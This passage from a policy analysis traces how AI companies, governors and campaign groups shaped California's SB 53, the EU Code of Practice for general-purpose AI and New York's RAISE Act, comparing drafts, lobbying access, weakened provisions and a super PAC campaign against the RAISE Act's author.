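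Three matches appeared only in the late amendments: vaguer descriptions of testing, the federal exclusion and the removal of contractors. These are the best places to look for the effect of Anthropic's "technical assistance", but other companies wanted them too. The trade groups welcomed the less detailed frameworks, and Gandhi described pressure from more than one company over the whistleblower provisions. The federal exclusion suited at least four companies, since the Defense Department had announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July.

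### Other explanations for the matches

Some of the resemblance between the bill and the companies' wishes probably did not come from lobbying. Encode AI announced the July expansion as a way to write into law the voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presents the bill as enacting the recommendations of Newsom's experts. The two accounts are compatible, and both fit the July text well.

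Even the 15-day deadline, which looks like the most specific match, may have come from another source. The EU's AI Act generally gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report a serious incident, and the committee's staff said that SB 53 drew on the Act. Anthropic may have asked for a period that European legislators had already chosen.

The expert report doesn't explain the September text well, though. The experts recommended independent evaluation and whistleblower protection for contractors, and the late amendments removed both. The experts also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, but the amendments raised the size threshold that the committee had added in July.

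Newsom's veto of SB 1047 may explain more. Wiener needed to avoid a second veto, and when Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Mebust also listed the governor's office among the participants in the discussions that led to the changes. So Newsom's staff probably influenced the late text directly, and they may have asked for cuts that no company had explicitly requested.

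If they did, the cuts didn't all follow from the reasons Newsom had given a year earlier. In his veto message, he had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models. The July version of SB 53 partly addressed this by covering all of a large developer's foundation models, but the September version took the smaller ones out again. He hadn't objected to outside audits in the message either. The governor's office might have had other concerns that he left out of the message, such as the cost to the state's largest industry. It might also have passed on what companies had told it, in which case the distinction between its wishes and theirs doesn't matter much.

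The second round of cuts may not have been needed to avoid a veto. Before the September text appeared, Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047, put the chance that Newsom would sign the bill by the end of the month at about 75 percent. That was one observer's guess, but it suggests the bill already looked acceptable once the audits were removed.

### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the final amendments and ten days after the audits were dropped from the bill. It was the first large AI company to do so. Amodei told KQED that SB 1047 would have required tests so precise that they would soon have been out of date, and that SB 53 struck a better balance. He also liked the exemption for smaller companies, saying that Anthropic didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" it.

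In its letter of support, quoted by the committee's staff, Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and other leading companies already followed. It argued that without a law, companies might cut back their safety programmes to compete, and that a common duty would create a level playing field. This is a respectable reason to want regulation, but a company whose rivals would have to match what it already does could also be expected to give it. The letter also said that the bill put the experts' principle of "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure. By then, legislators had removed the outside audits, which would have provided most of the verification.

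The order of events doesn't show that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because of the amendments. Amodei said the bill could go further, so he might have supported the July version as well. In 2024 Anthropic listed its conditions in a public letter, but it published no such list before endorsing SB 53. Jack Clark, the company's co-founder and head of policy, later said he was proud to have worked with Wiener to "develop practical safeguards", which sounds like more than answering technical questions. But neither he nor Wiener named a clause that came out of that work.

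The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September by 57 votes to 7, and the Senate agreed the next day by 29 votes to 8. After Newsom signed it, Meta, which had set up a political fund to resist AI regulation, called the law "a positive step".

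## Do open drafting and independent chairs limit the companies? The EU Code of Practice

Changes to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are easier to trace than the late cuts to SB 53, which nobody outside the Capitol can attribute to anyone. Thirteen outside experts wrote the Code between September 2024 and July 2025 and published three drafts before the final version, so anyone can see in which round a clause changed. That makes the Code a good test of whether companies depend on private access to get the changes they want.

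### From the AI Act to a code

The AI Act has only a few articles on general-purpose models. Every company that offers such a model in the EU must document it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. By default, a model counts as posing systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

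The Act does not specify how thoroughly a company has to test, or what counts as reducing a risk. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail eventually. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) explains that the Code is there to help companies comply until those standards exist.

Article 56 of the Act requires the Commission's AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. The Office may invite all providers of general-purpose models to help draft one, while civil society groups, academics and other companies may "support the process". The Act itself therefore gave the providers a stronger claim to take part than anyone else.

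The Commission divided the thirteen experts among four working groups as chairs and vice-chairs. The groups covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical measures against those risks, and companies' internal governance. Nine of the experts wrote the safety chapter, published as Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and Markus Anderljung, first author of the 2023 paper warning how easily an industry can capture a regulator that knows less than it does.

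The second draft shows how a round worked. The chairs published it on 19 December 2024, and written comments were due by 15 January. The European Commission said the working groups would meet that week, model providers would have a workshop the next week, and representatives of the member states would have theirs the week after. The chairs then revised the text and published the third draft on 11 March 2025, about three weeks later than planned, with comments due by 30 March.

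The public saw no new text for the next three and a half months. The chairs missed the Act's deadline of 2 May, and the Commission published the final version on 10 July. According to the law firm Freshfields' guide *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), the text still needed approval from the Commission and the member states, which it received within a month.

### What a company gets for signing

The final Code has three chapters. According to the European Commission, the transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

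Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it meets the Act's obligations. *AI Act* (2025), by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, calls this a presumption of compliance, although the Act reserves that benefit for companies that follow official European standards. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way, and the Commission has said it will check such companies more strictly. The Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine, which can reach 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover.

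The signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. They therefore keep some influence over what the text means in practice after the public drafting has ended. Outside Europe, OpenAI has tried to get California to accept participation in the Code in place of the state's own requirements.

### Who could talk to the chairs

On 30 April 2025, between the third draft and the final text, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and Germany's LobbyControl, accused the technology companies of weakening the Code. Their investigation, *Coded for Privileged Access*, draws on interviews with people involved in the drafting, several of them anonymous, and on confidential lobby papers that Microsoft and Google had sent to member states.

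According to the two groups, the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part, but only the model providers could attend the dedicated workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of those invited. Sources told the groups that the organisers had promised to send the minutes of these workshops to the other participants but never did.

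The rest took part in large online meetings. They submitted questions beforehand through a polling tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or type comments, so they reacted to one another with emojis. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council never received the participant list she had asked for, so she wrote down the names she saw on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to Dinah van der Geest of the free-speech organisation Article 19, the organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

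Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said that all participants could engage "through the same channels", according to Kroet's Euronews article *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own timetable, which included separate workshops for providers.

Google complained in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. It was right about the numbers, judging by the campaigners' figures, which put providers at fewer than one in ten of the approved organisations. But an organisation that speaks to the chairs in a workshop of about thirty companies is much more likely to be heard than one competing to have its question among the ten selected. Giving providers this access is defensible because they have to carry out whatever the chairs write. Jimmy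 Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society at all.

The evidence about access is therefore good, but the evidence that access changed the text is weaker. Corporate Europe Observatory, which exists to expose corporate lobbying, looked only for changes that favoured the companies, and it published before the final text appeared. It also relied on matches between lobby papers and the third draft. The papers it had seen went to member states rather than to the chairs, so someone would still have to show how the requests reached the people writing the Code.

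### The consultants

The two groups also objected to the firms the Commission hired to help the AI Office run the process. These were the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. Wavestone had won a contract to help French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot, and received a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Accenture, which sells generative AI services and works with most of the big American providers, had bought Intellera in April 2024. The think tank's corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

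According to the investigation's sources, the consultants managed stakeholders, prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. The summaries could matter because a chair facing hundreds of submissions may read little else. The groups showed that the consultants had commercial ties, but not that they had slanted anything. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest but could be a political problem.

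On 4 June 2025, the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* reports that they argued the Commission should have rejected bidders with a commercial interest in the rules, and cited a 2020 case in which the Ombudsman had warned against awarding contracts to such bidders. They also said the Commission had not responded to them, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

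The complaint seems to have no published outcome. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* described three AI inquiries that the Ombudsman still had open in spring 2026, none of which concerned the consultants. The Ombudsman may have turned the complaint down or settled it quietly, so the complaint tells us little about whether the Commission broke its own rules.

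### The last months before publication

At the end of June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a more serious charge in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. They wrote that the Commission had given a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Paul Nemitz had just retired as a principal adviser at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati works at The Future Society, a nonprofit. If they were right, the drafting stopped being open in the final months, when the text was nearly settled.

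The article doesn't name the favoured companies, cite documents or identify a clause that changed, though Nemitz's career makes it likely that he heard things outsiders did not. Their claim can be partly checked by comparing the March draft with the July text, because private pressure late in the process should have led to differences between them. A company might also have used its access to block an improvement, which neither document would show.

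### The complaint that the drafts went too far

The companies thought the chairs had favoured the other side. In a lobby paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Google and Microsoft argued that it went beyond the AI Act and would hold back innovation. The American government's mission to the EU repeated these arguments in a letter to the Commission in April 2025 and, according to the campaign groups' investigation, suggested pausing the Act. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that after the third draft, industry bodies still saw serious problems with copyright, transparency and "burdensome" outside risk assessments.

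Whether a draft goes beyond the Act is a legal question whose answer varies by clause. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse of AI agents, while the Code demands extensive measures against misuse and strong cybersecurity. This gives the companies' complaint some support. But the Act does require providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a code that only repeated that duty would not have helped companies comply.

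The final Code may fall short of the Act on energy use. The Act requires providers to keep information on their models' energy consumption. The Code excuses them in some cases when they lack the data, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the Ombudsman that this exemption violated the law (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

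The Commission had told Lagodinsky that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate and could not amend individual clauses. The Ombudsman asked it to justify that position (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). She closed the inquiry in October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). Independent chairs may make a text harder for companies to influence, but once the chairs had finished the Code, the Commission could treat a doubtful clause as someone else's decision.

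### Five provisions through the drafts

The second draft was stricter than the first in some respects. It introduced new obligations for providers, according to *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a post on Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog. Most of the weakening came with the third draft. The table traces five provisions from the second draft to the final text.

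| Provision | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation of the riskiest models | Wider duty | Narrower duty | Still a duty, with two exceptions | Towards providers, but short of the optional rule that industry wanted |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the list of risks every signatory must assess | Optional in most cases | Not on the fixed list, but signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights | Towards providers, then partly back |
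| Datasets obtained from others | Check that they comply with copyright | Reasonable efforts to obtain information | No specific measure | Towards providers in both rounds |
| Output that infringes copyright | Ban on infringing uses | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk | Safeguards to prevent it, and a ban in the terms of use | Towards providers, then back towards rightsholders |
| Key performance indicators | Included | Removed | None | Towards providers |

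Industry wanted the Code to encourage outside assessment without requiring it. A submission on the third draft argued that the AI Act lets a company choose between internal and external testing, that the science of evaluation is immature and that few outside assessors are competent. By then the chairs had already narrowed the requirement for outside assessment, as LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) reported.

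The final safety chapter requires companies to have qualified, independent evaluators test a model, with two exceptions. A company may skip this testing if it can show that the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, which it can usually do only for its own models. For instance, if outsiders tested a model in March, the company might release a slightly altered version in May without new outside tests. A company may also release a model without outside tests if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

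The second exception addresses the companies' point that evaluators are scarce but keeps the duty for when evaluators are available, as one would expect if a company's expertise had improved a rule. It could also become a loophole if companies decide too easily that nobody is qualified. The AI Office seems to be monitoring compliance with the duty. When it first used its investigative powers, on 29 August 2026, its binding requests for information covered independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026).

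Companies failed to remove outside model testing from the EU Code of Practice, even though they had regular workshops with the chairs. Less than two months after the EU published the code, California's legislators dropped outside audits from SB 53, though these audits were a different kind of check.

The second draft of the Code divided risks into systemic ones, which signatories had to assess and reduce, and additional ones for them to consider. It listed large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. Google and Microsoft each asked to have it moved to the additional risks, and campaign groups found that the two companies had used identical words. The third draft made the change.

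Suppose thousands of employers use the same model to rank job applicants, and it marks down people with foreign-sounding names. The second draft would have required the company that built the model to look for this problem. The third required this only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. The company could argue that the risk didn't meet the second condition because a much weaker model would make the same mistake.

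*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights organisation CDT, objected that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights, and that one of the Act's recitals gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament also wrote to the Commission with their concerns.

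But the phrase about high-impact capabilities comes from the same definition in the Act, so the chairs had a legal reason for the change that didn't depend on Google or Microsoft. The identical wording shows that the two companies coordinated or copied from the same trade association, but not that they persuaded the chairs.

The final text (Samwald et al.) partly reversed the March draft's changes and came closer to what civil society wanted. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also list other possible systemic risks, and in doing so consider risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination. In the hiring example, though, the company could still conclude that the problem doesn't meet the definition of a systemic risk, and that conclusion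 stands unless the AI Office objects.

A source at a nonprofit told the campaign groups that industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. The second draft would have required companies to check that datasets they got from others complied with copyright. Google and Microsoft objected that such measures would reverse the burden of proof by making companies show they had followed the law before anyone had accused them of breaking it.

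The third draft called only for reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information about these datasets, and weakened commitments to publish information about compliance. Writers and publishers objected, as did COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain, which criticised the lack of transparency (*3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025).

The chairs left the separate measure on third-party datasets out of the final copyright chapter. A company that buys a book collection from a data broker is still bound by copyright law, but it no longer promises in the Code to find out where the books came from, which almost nobody outside the company could discover. Nina George of the European Writers' Council told the campaign groups that unless a company names the individual works it used, authors can't complain or check whether it respected their opt-outs.

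The companies did less well on infringing output. The final chapter requires signatories to use proportionate technical safeguards to prevent their models from reproducing protected works, and to ban infringing uses in their terms. It also keeps the duties to respect machine-readable opt-outs when collecting web pages and to handle complaints from rightsholders. UGGC Avocats' list of the final measures includes infringing output, opt-outs and complaints.

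The third draft removed key performance indicators, which would have specified concrete evidence that a company had carried out a measure. The chairs wrote in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had focused on streamlining the structure and on clarifying and simplifying the text. The European Commission counted 16 safety commitments in that draft, and the July text has ten. Industry had asked the chairs to merge overlapping commitments, though any editor would probably have advised the same. Fewer commitments need not mean fewer duties, but without indicators it is harder for the AI Office to tell whether a company has done enough.

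The changes don't fit the idea that companies win whenever they know more. On outside evaluation, where they could claim expertise, they got an exception rather than an optional rule. They gained most on copyright checks, where their main argument was legal and the cost to them was high. The changes between March and July give only limited support to Nemitz and Oueslati's suspicion about late access. The measure on third-party datasets disappeared in that period, but the provisions on infringing output and fundamental rights became stronger.

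Politics may explain some of the weakening in March. At a summit in February 2025, about a week after Meta and Google had criticised the draft, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The American vice-president attacked European AI regulation at the same summit. The chairs were formally independent, but the Commission would have to approve their text and companies could refuse to sign it.

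### Who signed, and what refusal shows

Anthropic, Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which imposes the heaviest duties. It rejected the transparency and copyright chapters, which apply to every provider, and called the copyright provisions an overreach. This again suggests that copyright was a more sensitive subject than safety. The European Commission notes that, because xAI did not sign those two chapters, it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright obligations.

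Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. It said the Code went beyond the Act, much as it had argued in its lobby paper. Meta had been on the list for the provider workshops and had lobbied governments, and the text had become lighter, so its refusal is good evidence that access did not let a company dictate the result.

The possibility that companies would refuse to sign had probably helped them before that. A civil society representative told the campaign groups that the Code would be "a joke" if the companies did not sign it, so the drafters would give them enough to get their signatures, though not everything. In Nemitz and Oueslati's view, the Commission had also come to judge the Code's success by whether the largest companies signed. Companies could use this leverage without private meetings, because the chairs could read in the newspapers that Google was doubtful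 and that Meta was threatening to stay out.

Accounts of Meta's threat not to sign the code differ. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, while Nemitz and Oueslati say it announced its refusal in February, months before the text was final. The chairs had a reason to make concessions to Meta if its refusal was conditional, but not if it had already decided. Even then, concessions might have reassured Google. Google signed, but it is not known which concession, if any, it was waiting for.

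The Commission could have reduced this leverage. Under the Act it may formally approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, and it could have written common rules itself if the chairs had failed to produce an adequate text. Nemitz and Oueslati urged it to adopt the Code even without the companies' signatures, possibly in a more rigorous version. In early 2026 the Ombudsman was still asking on what grounds the Commission would decide whether to approve the Code formally. Threatening to write the rules without the companies would have been awkward for the Commission, which had just promised them no extra burden.

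Refusing to sign the Code may carry risks beyond the extra work of proving compliance. Nemitz and Oueslati think American courts could treat a refusal to follow the Code as evidence of negligence, but no case has tested this. The AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its first information requests on safety and security went to unnamed companies, so outsiders can't yet tell whether Meta has faced closer scrutiny than the signatories because it refused to sign.

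## The companies or the governor? New York's RAISE Act

The largest change to New York's RAISE Act came six months after both houses passed it. In the second week of December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul crossed out the whole bill and offered its sponsors a text taken almost word for word from California's SB 53. Unlike the drafts of the EU Code, which were published and could be compared, Hochul's proposal was private, and the public knows about it from people who read it and spoke to reporters anonymously. The final law and much of what the sponsors said about the bargaining are public, though.

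### The bill that passed in June

Alex Bores, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, has a master's degree in machine learning and used to work for the data company Palantir. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, he said he gave the top AI companies an early draft in 2024 and another that December. Some replied with detailed comments. Others didn't, and he said some of these, particularly venture capital firms in California, later spent heavily to defeat the bill.

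As introduced, the bill required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but it lost both provisions before the vote. MultiState reports that Bores's office thought New York's labour law already provided most of the whistleblower protections, but gives no reason for dropping the audits.

The bill that passed on 12 June was still stricter than SB 53 in one basic respect. SB 53 requires a company to publish a safety framework and follow it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) also required a company's safety plan to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The company had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It couldn't release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The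 attorney general could seek penalties or a court order over any breach, even if no one had been hurt.

The bill would therefore have barred a company from releasing a model that did badly in its own tests, even if the company published the results. In this respect the bill was closer to the vetoed SB 1047 than to the law Newsom signed.

### The governor's version and the final law

Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* first reported the rewrite. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* confirmed the main points through people who had reviewed the document. The table compares the proposal with the bill, the final law and SB 53.

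| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Full duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Full duties above $500 million; lighter duties for smaller frontier developers | Full duties above $500 million; lighter duties for smaller frontier developers |
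| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban | No ban | No ban |
| Oversight office | None; reports go to the attorney general and the homeland security division | None reported | New office in the Department of Financial Services | None; reports go to the Office of Emergency Services |

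The switch from spending to revenue matters for companies that train powerful models before they have much to sell. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, the start-up led by Ilya Sutskever, which is thought to do large training runs without earning revenue. The June bill would probably have covered the company in full. The final law would give it only the lighter duties, and only if it passed the computing threshold.

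The rewrite also dropped a clause on distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. The clause was meant to cover companies like China's DeepSeek, and one of Lapowsky's sources said that Hochul had "let China off the hook". Dropping it may have made less difference than that suggests, because the June bill applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, and a company that distilled cheaply could have spent less.

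Under the state's procedure, Hochul and the sponsors had about ten days to agree. One of Lapowsky's sources described the governor's message as "take it or leave it", but she made concessions. The sponsors recovered the 72-hour deadline, which now runs from when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and got higher penalties for repeat violations. Two small edits also affect the safety framework. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* points out that a company in California describes how it "approaches" each topic, while in New York it must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

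The 72-hour deadline matters less than it seems to, because the list of reportable events became much shorter. Under the June text, a company would have had to report a theft of model weights that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final law adopts California's condition that the theft must result in death or injury. Gounardes's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the sponsors had written the original clause "to close a loophole" in California's law. The outlet says that reports now come only after harm. That is nearly right, but New York also copied SB 53's rule on models that deceive their developers, which can require a report before any harm occurs.

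The attorney general lost some powers too. The June bill gave that office access to the safety plan with almost nothing blacked out and allowed it to ask a court for an order. The final act does neither.

The new office could turn out to be the sponsors' biggest gain. Under the amending law (New York State Senate (2026)), large developers must file an ownership statement every two years and pay the office's running costs. The office will publish an annual report from 2028. It can also write rules, and may consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. A determined superintendent might use these powers to ask for earlier warnings, though a company could argue in court that the legislature had just removed that duty.

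Some of the replacement text is stricter than the June bill. It lowers the casualty threshold for a catastrophe from 100 to more than 50, and it adds a requirement that large developers send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December and the chapter amendment with the agreed changes on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The original June text was due to take effect on 19 March, so on paper New York seems to have had the strictest frontier AI law in the country for about a week. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

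### California's wording in New York

According to the San Francisco Public Press, the provisions New York took from California's SB 53 are about a 95 percent match for the original text. New York's legislators also copied the bill's opening findings, including the one about industry best practice and the one that lists wildfire forecasting among the benefits of AI, which now refers to New Yorkers.

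The text New York copied from California's law includes several clauses that companies had wanted there. One is the exclusion for lawful federal activity, which covers Anthropic's 2024 request about military operations. Another is the option of reporting incidents under an approved federal standard, which faintly resembles what OpenAI had asked of Newsom. The condition that a theft of weights must injure someone takes up only 12 of the copied lines, by the Public Press's count. Nobody has said who asked for that condition when legislators narrowed SB 53 in its last weeks.

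Influencing a law this way takes little effort. In California, companies had to object to particular clauses, and some of their objections failed. In New York they did lobby, but mostly they had to win the argument that the state should match California, and each softened clause followed from that. That argument is also harder to oppose in public, since asking for consistent rules sounds more reasonable than asking for weaker ones.

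Lapowsky compares the episode to the technology industry's campaign to have states pass copies of the same light privacy law, but sees an important difference. Residents of a state without a privacy law have no privacy rights, whereas an AI developer bound by SB 53 already has to write a framework and report incidents in California. A copy of that law elsewhere therefore adds little except another attorney general who can enforce it. One of her sources saw hardly any difference between signing the proposed text and vetoing the bill. That was a fair judgment of the proposal, but the final law does more.

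New York did not copy the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes. Companies had pressed Wiener hard about those protections, so the omission suits them. But the sponsors had removed their own whistleblower section before the June vote, long before Hochul's proposal.

In January 2026, Newsom boasted in his State of the State address that New York had "adopted our approach". Gounardes introduced the amending bill the same day.

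### Who wanted the rewrite

Gounardes confirmed to the Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on adopting California's approach, and said that the sponsors "could not get them to see our point of view". Her office's reasons for wanting it are much less clear.

Hochul gave two reasons. She wrote in her approval memo that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). In her press release, she said that the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind.

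The complaint about specificity has some merit. The June bill never said how much risk reduction was "appropriate", and Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general read the word "reasonable". SB 53 is more definite about which topics a framework must cover, but it lets each company decide what level of safety is enough. Hochul's version therefore made the documents more uniform without clarifying how safe companies must be. Vagueness also can't explain why the penalty was cut from $10 million to $1 million, since both figures are equally specific.

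The wish for uniform rules explains more, because it accounts for every change the table shows in her December proposal. It was also the lobbyists' argument. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* reports that technology lobbyists negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53, arguing that industry needed certainty. Andrews' *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that, after the signing, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the New York Times that having similar laws in two large states was good for policy. Companies favor governors who want consistent rules, but governors also have their own reasons to want them, so Hochul may have held this view before any lobbyist argued for it.

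It is hard to tell how closely Hochul's text matched what the trade group Tech:NYC had asked for. Dayen, the editor of The American Prospect, notes that a Tech:NYC representative had told the New York Times that the group wanted the bill to look more like California's law, and that Hochul's text did this. When she signed, Tech:NYC (2025) called the alignment "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". But Lapowsky's sources say that her proposal went further than the group had asked, and that in talks with lawmakers Tech:NYC had preferred some of the June wording. The group declined to comment. The sources disliked the proposal and had a motive to make the governor look extreme, but people who wanted to blame the industry would be unlikely to invent a story in which its lobbyists asked for less.

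Hochul's office also copied the $500 million revenue threshold from California's law, although three trade groups had opposed it there because it ignored a model's actual risk. If the office had been working from a list of industry requests, it would probably have edited the June bill clause by clause. Instead it replaced the whole bill, including the findings, which looks more like a decision to adopt another state's law and argue about the exceptions later. Two other lobby groups, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, had asked Hochul to veto the bill outright, so they got less than they wanted.

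Dayen puts more weight on money. The venture capitalist Ron Conway, who had opposed the bill for months, and Tech:NYC had both recently held fundraisers for Hochul, who faced re-election in November 2026. The Public Press adds that Conway and Tech:NYC's president, Julie Samuels, had helped Hochul raise money on a trip to San Francisco. Neither account gives the amounts. On the other side, Bores co-hosted an event on 3 October that raised nearly $250,000 for her. Some of Dayen's sources suspected that she had kept the bill on her desk for so long to collect donations from both camps. If so, this would explain the delay better than it explains the bill's text. Her spokesperson said that donations have no impact on the governor's decisions.

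An anonymous person who had read Hochul's proposal told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." The super PAC is Leading the Future, which is funded by technology investors and had promised to defeat Bores in his campaign for Congress. It ran its first advertisement against him in the same week that Hochul sent her proposal. Her staff must have written the proposal before then, so the advertisement can't have prompted it, but the group had announced its plans in November, and those could have influenced her. This is still only one person's guess about her motives.

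The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had been spending for longer. It signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in New York in 2025, and, according to Transformer, its Google advertisements against the RAISE Act appeared more than six million times. Gounardes said that he felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the December negotiations. But the negotiations made the text stricter than the governor's opening offer. The pressure may still have stopped the sponsors from winning back more.

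President Trump's executive order against state AI laws is the weakest of the suggested causes. He signed it on 11 December, days after Hochul sent her proposal, though he had already said it was coming. The order threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband funding. Worry about it might have led Hochul to choose wording that was already law in another state, so as not to stand out. But she signed the bill eight days after the order, and Berman and Oberfield read that as defiance.

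These explanations are compatible. The companies wanted New York's law to match California's, and the governor made it match. Both sponsors have spoken publicly about industry pressure, and Fox News reported that Bores blamed Big Tech for the governor's decision to rewrite the bill. But the sponsors were bargaining against her office, so they could more easily see what it insisted on than why. The details that most favour the companies came from Sacramento, where the record is closed. Expertise is the weakest explanation, because no company or official seems to have offered a technical reason for lowering the penalties or dropping the ban on unsafe releases.

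### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it supports. By the end of March 2026 it had raised $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). About 99 percent of that came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the super PAC and its affiliated groups claimed to have raised more than $140 million by April.

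OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterm elections, and Brockman donates in a "personal capacity", according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. The distinction matters legally, but probably less to a legislator targeted by the advertisements.

Bores was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. The first advertisement attacked the RAISE Act as a law that would "crush innovation". Later ones criticized his past job at Palantir and the donations he had received from its employees. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, more than it had spent on any earlier race, and he was the only candidate it opposed, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

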